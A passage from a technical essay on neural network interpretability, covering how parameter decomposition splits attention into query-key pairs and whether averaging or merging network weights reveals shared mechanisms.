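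A second test compared decompositions of different sizes. In 57% of cases, a feature in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. I give this result less weight. Two subcomponents count as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions is above 0.5, but even two VPD runs of the same size, differing only in their random seed, had an average best-match similarity of 0.48. Many subcomponents probably had no match at all, which would lower the share with more than one. The flat count in the first test does not have this problem.

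### Splitting attention into pairs

Parameter decomposition adds most in attention, where transcoders do not apply in any obvious way. An attention head scores each pair of positions by comparing a query from one with a key from the other. The model stores the query weights of all six heads in one matrix, so a query subcomponent $\vec{u}_c\vec{v}_c^{\,\top}$ has a single input direction $\vec{v}_c$, while $\vec{u}_c$ has 128 entries for each head. We write $\vec{u}_c^{\,h}$ for the entries that belong to head $h$, and we write the key subcomponents as $\vec{s}_d\,\vec{t}_d^{\,\top}$ in the same way.

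The query at position $i$ is then $\sum_c \vec{u}_c^{\,h}(\vec{v}_c\cdot\vec{x}_i)$ and the key at position $j$ is $\sum_d \vec{s}_d^{\,h}(\vec{t}_d\cdot\vec{x}_j)$. This model also rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, which amounts to a matrix $R_\tau$ that depends on the distance $\tau$ between them. Multiplying out the two sums gives the attention score, apart from a constant scale:

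$$Z^h_{ij}=\sum_{c,d}\,(\vec{v}_c\cdot\vec{x}_i)\;\Big[(\vec{u}_c^{\,h})^\top R_\tau\,\vec{s}_d^{\,h}\Big]\;(\vec{t}_d\cdot\vec{x}_j)$$

The score is a sum over pairs, each with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The first and last factors depend on the tokens and are the same in every head. The factor in brackets comes from the weights alone and differs by head and by distance. In the model's second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, giving 720 pairs.

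In one pair, the query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%, so both are active almost regardless of the text. The factor in brackets is large at short distances and small or negative at longer ones, so the pair raises attention to recent tokens, whatever they are. This effect is strongest in the layer's previous-token head and weaker in several others.

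Both subcomponents have nonzero weights in every head, but this is weak evidence that the computation is spread across heads, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges. A subcomponent spans all the heads by default, and training does not penalise it for doing so. Even a vector $\vec{u}_c$ of random numbers would have nonzero entries for each head.

The ablations are much better evidence. As described earlier, removing the query subcomponent destroyed recent-token attention in several heads. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no distinguishable effect on average attention. The researchers also subtracted only this pair's term from the scores, leaving the query subcomponent's other pairs in place, and recent-token attention disappeared again.

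These experiments show that one small part of the weights controls the same behaviour in several heads, but not that the heads work together. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so deleting the subcomponent's entries for one head would leave the attention of the others unchanged. The subcomponent could equally be a bundle of separate previous-token mechanisms that respond to the same input direction. VPD would favour bundling them, because one part that is always needed adds less to the training loss than six. One entry is still shorter and more informative than six in a summary, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the heads depend on one another.

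The heads may also do different things with the tokens they attend to. The researchers compared the directions that each head's value and output weights take from the residual stream, and found that these overlap between heads about as much as they would for random matrices, or slightly less. If the result holds, the layer may be using one attention pattern to move more information than a single head could carry.

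### A query part with two uses

The same query subcomponent forms a second important pair with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". That key subcomponent is important on 16% of tokens. The pair raises attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. The previous-token head also takes part, which is consistent with only about 60% of its attention going to the preceding token.

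The description depends on the level of analysis. In a list of heads, the two behaviours share most of a layer. In a list of subcomponents, they share one query part but use different key parts. In a list of pairs, they are completely separate. All three descriptions can be correct, but only the list of subcomponents shows what the behaviours have in common. The claim that both behaviours causally depend on the query part is less secure, because the evidence for the boundary behaviour comes from interaction strengths and example prompts, without an ablation like the one for recent tokens.

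Other subcomponents are more local. One query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and for "there". These pairs act mainly in one head and a little in a second. A subcomponent can also be active without being important. This query subcomponent is strongly active on most such verbs, as in "he was", but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because otherwise there is no matching key. The matching is also rather crude, since it can make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

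### Several functions inside one head

While VPD finds single functions spread over several heads, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for several functions within one head. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms

$$M=\sum_k \sigma_k\,\vec{a}_k\,\vec{b}_k^{\,\top}$$

in which the $\vec{a}_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $\vec{b}_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of each term. They applied it to each head's combined query and key weights, to its combined value and output weights, and to the matrices of the MLP blocks. They then trained a mask over these terms, much as Mondorf and colleagues did for individual units.

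Ahmad and colleagues tested this on IOI, on choosing between "he" and "she", and on judging which number is greater. A sparse set of terms closely reproduced the model's behaviour, and terms in heads from the known IOI circuit had higher mask values than those in other heads. They conclude that heads such as the name movers contain several overlapping functions in different directions. They report that scaling the activity along certain directions reliably shifted predictions between "he" and "she".

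SVD has a practical advantage over VPD, since it needs no training and gives essentially the same terms every time. But it chooses them from the matrix alone, without regard to which inputs occur or what later layers do. For the small network with a shared unit, it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}(1,2,1)+\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}(1,0,-1)$$

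If only $h_1$ is active, both terms are necessary. The first adds 0.5 to each output, and the second adds 0.5 to $y_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from $y_2$. Without the second term, $h_1$ would appear to influence both tasks, although it influences only one. SVD also cannot return more terms than the matrix's rank, so, as Braun and colleagues point out, it could not recover the five features of a toy network that represents them in two dimensions. Their method found vectors whose directions matched all five almost exactly, though their magnitudes were about 10% too small.

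The learned masks also meet a weaker requirement than VPD's, since they identify terms that are enough for a whole task without requiring the remaining terms to be removable in any combination. Because the study splits each head separately, it cannot detect a function that spans several heads. Its conclusion still fits the VPD results, in which one head takes part in both recent-token and boundary attention. A single head can contribute to several behaviours or perform only part of one.

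### How robust the decomposition is

VPD does not fully achieve its third aim. The researchers measured how much an adversary could change the model's predictions by ablating only subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant. They varied the adversary's number of optimisation steps and required it to use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch of 128.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
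|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With enough steps, the adversary can therefore make the model confidently wrong without changing anything that the decomposition marks as necessary.

Complete robustness to removing unused circuits may be too strict a requirement. Suppose a layer in superposition contains 1,000 circuits that the current input does not use. Half add 0.01 to some value and half subtract 0.01, so together they cancel. Removing a random half of them usually changes the value by less than about 0.3, but an adversary that removes the 500 negative ones changes it by 5, which could overwhelm a real signal. We would probably still want to call these circuits unused.

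This explanation is limited because such noise differs from one text to the next, and the researchers made the adversary reuse its choices across the batch to stop it from exploiting noise in individual texts. A divergence of 40.2 despite that restriction suggests that the decomposition also has some systematic faults. The researchers expect much better robustness is possible. For now, they suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations people would realistically make, and say it is unclear whether this one is robust enough to combine explanations of single inputs into larger ones. VPD has therefore partly met its aim of a guarantee about unions of parts, but each union still needs its own test.

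An editing experiment gives some idea of how separable a subcomponent is in practice. The researchers found a subcomponent that is important when the model completes emoticons, and changed its output direction to make the model write the surprised face ":o". This worked, with some side effects on other text. A standard fine-tuning method had smaller side effects than the edit when trained on 947 examples. With only ten, it did better near the emoticons but worse on the rest of the data. The researchers chose this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result is weak evidence about subcomponents that several tasks share.

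### Different runs and different layers

Running VPD on the same model with a different random seed gives different subcomponents. When whole rank-one matrices from two runs were paired with their best matches, their average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained matrices and 1 for a perfect match. The matrices' input and output directions, compared separately, scored about 0.5, which is the fairest figure to compare with the scores for transcoders' feature directions. Transcoders trained on layer activity were more consistent, at 0.61 to 0.81, and those trained on the final output were less consistent, at 0.35 to 0.44.

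*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that one network may have many equally good decompositions. This would fit what Méloux and colleagues found when they counted valid explanations of small XOR networks. A claim about one shared subcomponent therefore needs to hold across several runs, because a second run might split the query part for recent tokens and text boundaries in two, or merge it with something else, and fit the model just as well.

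VPD leaves a larger gap in grouping weights across layers. Each subcomponent lies in one matrix, so even a simple mechanism that uses an MLP block needs at least two subcomponents, one for the weights into the neurons and one for the weights out. The researchers developed a clustering method that merges subcomponents, mainly those that are important at the same positions, when this shortens the overall description. They did not tune it carefully, and they rarely used it because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

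The method would also miss many mechanisms that involve attention. In an induction head, the query subcomponent acts at the current token and the key subcomponent at an earlier one, so the two might never be important at the same position. Clustering by position would put them in separate clusters, although neither does anything useful without the other.

The researchers instead drew attribution graphs between subcomponents for particular prompts to follow a computation from layer to layer. Nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph alone. The clearest case of a decomposition that represents a mechanism spanning two layers as one part is still the 2025 toy network, which had 50 neurons and 100 functions that the researchers knew in advance.

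## Averaging the weights of several networks

Weight averaging replaces several networks with one network whose weights are the means of the corresponding weights in the originals, whereas averaging over a single network's connections or inputs gives a shorter description of that network.

Most people who average the weights of several networks want a working model. The average often performs better than the original networks or combines their skills, and it takes no more compute to run than one of them. One could also treat the average as a description of what the networks have in common, on the theory that averaging preserves what they share and dilutes what is unique to each. For that purpose, the average has to work in the same way as the original networks as well as perform well, and good performance is much weaker evidence of this than it seems.

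### Two networks that compute the same function

A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

$$|x| = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

The first hidden unit has an input weight of 1, the second has an input weight of −1, and both have an output weight of 1. Swapping the two hidden units gives a second network, with input weights −1 and 1, that computes the same function. But the mean of the input weights is 0 for both units, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every $x$.

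These two networks have everything in common except the order of their units, and the average preserves none of it.

The same problem affects larger networks. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, never changes what the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them. Two independently trained networks will therefore almost never have matching units in the same positions.

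The usual remedy is to reorder one network's units before averaging. In the example, this means swapping the two units back. For larger networks, *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024) describes a procedure that goes through the layers in order and looks for the permutation $P_\ell$ that minimises

$$\lVert W_A^\ell - P_\ell\, W_B^\ell\, P_{\ell-1}^{\top}\rVert^2$$

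Here $W_A^\ell$ and $W_B^\ell$ are the two networks' weights into layer $\ell$. The matrix $P_\ell$ reorders that layer's units, and $P_{\ell-1}^{\top}$ accounts for the order already chosen for the previous layer. Other methods match units by their activity instead of their weights.

### Loss barriers

The average is the midpoint of a straight line between two networks, $\theta(t) = (1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B$, where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss $L$ on this line exceeds what we would get by interpolating between the losses at its ends:

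$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}\big[L(\theta(t)) - (1-t)L(\theta_A) - tL(\theta_B)\big]$$

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is zero or, in practice, too small to distinguish from noise. Researchers often permute one network's units before measuring the barrier.

For the two absolute-value networks, the network at position $t$ outputs $|1-2t|\,|x|$. On the inputs 1 and −1, the squared-error loss is $(1-|1-2t|)^2$. It is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1. Swapping the units back makes the two sets of weights identical, so the barrier is 0.

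Alignment can also work in real networks. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* reports that Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, and that barriers seem to shrink in wider networks and grow in deeper ones. The paper proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer: if the layer is wide enough and the training steps are small enough, with high probability some permutation makes the averaged network's output nearly equal to the average of the two networks' outputs.

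The proof works because the units of a very wide network develop almost independently during training. The units of the two networks are then like two large samples from the same distribution, so nearly every unit in one network has a close match in the other. In this setting, a good average does reflect parts that the networks share. For deeper networks, the proof requires the neurons' weights to be independent, and the paper does not establish whether training produces this independence.

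### Variance collapse

Matched units are rarely identical. Suppose two matched units $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1 across inputs, with correlation $r$. Their mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+1+2r}{4}=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

Averaging the weights produces exactly this mean in the first hidden layer, before the nonlinear function. The variance stays at 1 if $r = 1$ but falls to 0.7 if $r = 0.4$. In the absolute-value networks before alignment, the corresponding units compute $x$ and $-x$, so $r = -1$ and the variance is 0. Later layers receive the weakened signal and can weaken it further, until the averaged network responds in nearly the same way to every input, which is called variance collapse.

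In 2022, Jordan and colleagues proposed REPAIR, a correction that shifts and rescales each unit's activity in the averaged network so that its mean and spread return to the levels typical of the original networks. This can lower the barrier considerably, so a high barrier before the correction may come from weak signals in the averaged network, even if the two original networks work in much the same way.

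Rescaling can't separate signals that averaging has mixed. The correlation between the averaged unit and either original unit is $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, and multiplying the averaged unit by a constant does not change this correlation. With $r = 0$, the correlation is 0.71, and half of the variance in the rescaled unit comes from the other network. With $r = -1$, there is no signal left to rescale. The rescaled network is also no longer the plain average of the two sets of weights, so its performance is only indirect evidence about that average.

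### Checkpoints of one training run

Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in one training run, can usually be averaged without alignment. Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance tested this in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), with ordinary models of up to 70 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 200 billion.

Averaging checkpoints from the long middle phase of training, when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is constant, improved two models' scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The score rose from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token, and from 54.3 to 61.6 for a model with 100 billion parameters.

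Training normally ends with annealing, a phase in which the learning rate gradually falls. To compare averaging with annealing, the researchers continued one run for another 250 billion tokens, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints was better than either model at first, and later about as good as the annealed one. But averaging can make the model worse if the weights are still changing quickly. Early in training, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart did worse than the latest checkpoint.

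The ByteDance paper explains the gains by the shape of the loss near a minimum. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $k$ checkpoints $\theta_i$, its approximation can be rearranged to give

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i L(\theta_i) - L(\bar\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i (\theta_i-\bar\theta)^\top H\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

When the loss curves upwards in every direction, the right-hand side is positive unless all the checkpoints are identical, so the averaged network has a lower loss than the checkpoints' mean loss. The paper emphasises that checkpoints should deviate from the minimum in complementary directions, but under its own assumptions this is needed only for the averaged network to beat the best checkpoint, not to beat the mean.

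Suppose the loss is $\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$. Checkpoints at −1 and 1 both have a loss of 1, and averaging their weights gives a loss of 0. Checkpoints at 1 and 3 have losses of 1 and 9. Averaging their weights gives a loss of 4, which is lower than the mean of the two losses (5) but higher than the loss of the first checkpoint.

This explanation applies to any valley in the loss, whatever the network computes. Neighbouring checkpoints probably share most of their mechanisms, but the reason to think so is their shared training run, not the good performance of their average.

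### How early two runs separate

Starting from the same weights does not guarantee that two networks will average well. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Any difference at the end must come from that change.

For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a loss barrier by the end. Making the same change 0.5% of the way through training led to a much smaller barrier. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in the learning rate both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity.

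Permuting the units to match did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, rather than the same function with its units reordered. A better matching algorithm might still find a permutation that works, but they think this is unlikely because the same kind of matching does lower barriers between networks that start from different weights.

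Networks fine-tuned from a pretrained model are generally much more stable, which is one reason people can average them. However, more pretraining does not always help. Among fine-tuned BERT language models, the fully pretrained version had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. The distance between two sets of weights is not a reliable substitute for measuring the barrier. Larger distances went with larger barriers in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuned language models showed little or no such relationship.

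Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their final hidden representations, as measured by a version of CKA. They suggest that such networks may perform differently on individual examples.

### Models that use different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how barriers relate to mechanisms. They added an easy cue to images, such as a small box whose position indicates the correct class. Models trained on images with the box learn to rely on it, while models trained without it have to use the picture itself.

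They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the data leave their losses unaffected. The changes include removing the cue, randomising it, and replacing the picture while keeping the cue. This definition covers which properties of the input a model uses, not how it processes them. Under it, the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues matched to two different algorithms would have the same mechanism.

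Models that relied on different cues had a high barrier on the straight line between them, even after permutation. But the researchers could connect them by a curved path with low loss,

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_M+t^2\theta_B$$

where they trained the weights $\theta_M$ specifically to keep the loss low along the path. Models at different points on this path responded differently when the cue changed. A curved connection is therefore very weak evidence that two models have anything in common. Results that the paper builds on imply that some continuous low-loss path exists between any two good solutions if the network has enough spare units.

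The straight line between two models' weights seems more informative. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models have no linear mode connectivity, even after allowing for symmetries such as permutation, then their mechanisms must differ. Their main evidence comes from taking models that rely on a cue and fine-tuning them on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model usually remained linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models and the fine-tuned one came to ignore the cue.

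They then used the conjecture to design a fine-tuning method. It rewards a barrier between the new model and the old one, and encourages the new model to represent images similarly with and without the cue. In the following test, 60% of the original training images had the cue, and they fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it.

| CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning with a barrier |
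|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Correct cue | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Random cue | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct cue, random picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the cue even when the picture contradicted it. The barrier method almost eliminated this on CIFAR-10 but worked less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 65.0% with the correct cue and 36.4% with a random one. Without the barrier term, the CIFAR-10 model again followed the cue to some extent, scoring 24.4% on random pictures, so the barrier contributed to the improvement.

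### Whether a good average implies a shared mechanism

The conjecture is that a barrier implies different mechanisms. A good average would be evidence of a shared mechanism only if the converse also held, so that different mechanisms always produced a barrier. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the converse is false in general.

Suppose a model predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and in all the training data both inputs equal the correct answer. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input and (0, 1) use only the second, and both make perfect predictions. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), also makes perfect predictions, as does every other point on the line between them. So the barrier between the two models is zero, even though they rely on different inputs.

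The average does not accurately describe either model, although the training data would not reveal the difference. If the correct answer is 1 and we set $x_1$ to 0, the first model outputs 0, the second outputs 1, and the average outputs 0.5.

Lubana and colleagues prove a limited form of the converse for networks with one hidden layer of relu units and equal output weights. The absolute-value networks have this form, apart from a constant factor. When two such networks fit the data perfectly, the straight line between them has no barrier only if corresponding units are active on the same inputs. The absolute-value networks don't meet this condition before alignment, because the first unit is active for positive $x$ in one network and for negative $x$ in the other.

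When corresponding units agree, no unit switches on or off along the line, so the output changes linearly between two correct answers and stays correct. The next step in the proof is to argue that networks relying on cues of different complexity cannot have matching units. For example, a simple cue might need one threshold to separate the classes, while a complex cue needs several.

The paper presents this theorem as support for its conjecture, but the theorem is the converse, that different mechanisms imply a missing connection. It also excludes cues of equal complexity, like the two inputs above. Lubana and colleagues argue that such exceptions rarely matter in practice, because a network trained on data with several equally simple cues will tend to learn all of them. That may be true of ordinary training, but the argument is weaker for models trained on separate datasets, since each may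 have seen only one of the cues.

The conjecture is still open. If it is correct, the barriers in the single-weight experiment mean that changing one weight can alter which properties of an image a network relies on, though Kwok and colleagues did not test this. Alternatively, the copies may use the same properties but process them differently, which would contradict the conjecture. Or the matching algorithm may have missed a good permutation.

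### Fine-tuned copies of one base model

Most merging of language models starts with copies of a single base model that people have fine-tuned for different purposes. A common method, task arithmetic, adds up the changes that fine-tuning made:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model and $\theta_i$ are the $n$ fine-tuned copies. With $\lambda = 1/n$, this is the plain average of the copies. With a larger $\lambda$, the merged model keeps more of each change.

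Merging can succeed because two skills depend on separate weights. Suppose a model has one weight that only affects task 1 and another that only affects task 2. Both are 0 in the base model, and each task needs its weight to be 1. Fine-tuning on each task separately produces one copy with weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). Adding both changes to the base model gives (1, 1), which does both tasks perfectly. The plain average gives (0.5, 0.5), which does each task only halfway.

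For language models, the gains from merging copies without choosing them for compatibility are small. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and twelve publicly available fine-tuned copies of each. They merged random subsets using six methods and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic improved reliably as they merged more copies:

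| Copies merged | Share of merged models better than the base | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Most individual copies were worse than the base model, so the merged models' improvement did not come simply from one good copy. Two methods that reshape the changes instead of adding them did worse as the number of copies grew, and one lost 5.36 points on average with all twelve. These methods also moved the weights much further from the base model. The paper attributes task arithmetic's success to the method in effect averaging the changes, which keeps the merged model close to the base, although the paper's stated settings ($\lambda = 1$) would add the changes in full.

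The study also reports that merged models usually beat the best single copy, but this comparison is hard to trust. According to the paper's figures, 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B copies beat the supposedly best one, which is impossible if it was the best. The comparison with the base model does not have this problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, merges of four or more copies never beat the reference copy.

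Merging success also depends on more than the models themselves. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision transformers on 20 image-classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs using five methods. They measured success by how much of each original model's accuracy the merged model kept. Before merging, they computed 28 measures of how similar the two models were, then looked for a weighted combination of these measures that predicted success.

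The predictions of merging success had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with the results, so they account for roughly 20% to 49% of the variation. The most useful measures differed between merging methods, and some measures predicted success for one method and failure for another. A pair's merging success therefore can't directly measure how much the two models share, because that amount is the same whichever method is used.

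The most consistent signal was gradient alignment, which measures whether similar changes to the weights or inputs would reduce both models' losses. Gradient alignment is sensible to check when choosing models to merge, but it only describes how the models would respond to small changes. Two models could have well-aligned gradients while using different parts to produce their answers.

### Behaviour and internal representations

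Researchers mostly judge merged models by their benchmark scores. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, also examined the models' internal representations. They merged the instruction-tuned version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version specialised in either maths or code. They trained linear probes on the last layer of each model to measure how well that layer's activity encodes linguistic properties, such as word structure and grammar.

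The merged models scored between the two originals on most benchmarks and below both on hard maths problems. Yet probes often detected more information about word structure and grammar in the merged models than in either original, especially after merging with the maths model. Benchmark rankings correlated only weakly with probe rankings.

So a merged model can encode some information better than the originals and still perform worse than one of them. But neither result identifies the mechanisms involved. A probe shows that information is present in a layer's activity, but the model may not use it, and two models could encode the same property while computing it in different ways. To find out whether merging preserves a mechanism, researchers would have to ablate corresponding parts of the merged model and the originals and compare the effects.

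### A weight subspace common to many models

In late 2025, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* made a broader claim about shared structure. It reported that the weights of many models vary mainly along a small number of common directions, which form a shared subspace. The analysis covered more than 1,100 models, including 500 sets of low-rank changes to the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

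A subspace like this discards less than an average does, because each model keeps its own position along the shared directions instead of sharing one set of weights. If a few directions are enough, one can store many models in less space and possibly merge them more easily.

But weights can lie in the same subspace without producing the same computation. The input weights of the two absolute-value networks, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), lie on a line through zero, so one direction describes both exactly. Their average, (0, 0), is on the same line, but a network with those weights ignores its input. The models that use different cues, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also lie on one line with their average, and that average works even though the models share no cue.

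The Mistral changes all start from the same base model, which is a reason to expect similarities between them. Any 500 models lie in a subspace with at most 500 dimensions, whatever they compute, so the claim depends on how few directions are needed and whether the same directions fit models left out of the analysis. Even a very good fit would show that training tends to change weights in similar directions, but not that two tasks depend on the same component.

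### When an average is evidence of sharing

When an average of two networks works well, it is much stronger evidence that the networks are similar if they started from different random weights than if they were fine-tuned from the same base model. If networks with different starting weights can be aligned and averaged successfully, they probably have many similar units, because averaging unrelated units would usually weaken or scramble the signals. Fine-tuned copies inherit most of their weights from the base model, so their average can keep the base model's abilities even if the changes made by fine-tuning have nothing in common.

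Researchers can conclude even less from a failed average until they have tried to align the units and correct the loss of variance. Averaging the absolute-value networks fails completely, even though the networks are identical apart from the order of their units.

Testing the average on altered inputs would make the evidence stronger. In the example with two cues, the two models and their average all give different outputs when one input is changed, although all three are perfect on the training data. To show that the networks share a component, researchers would also need to ablate the corresponding part in each network and check that performance drops on the same tasks. If the average also passes this test, it is a reasonable description of that component in all the networks.
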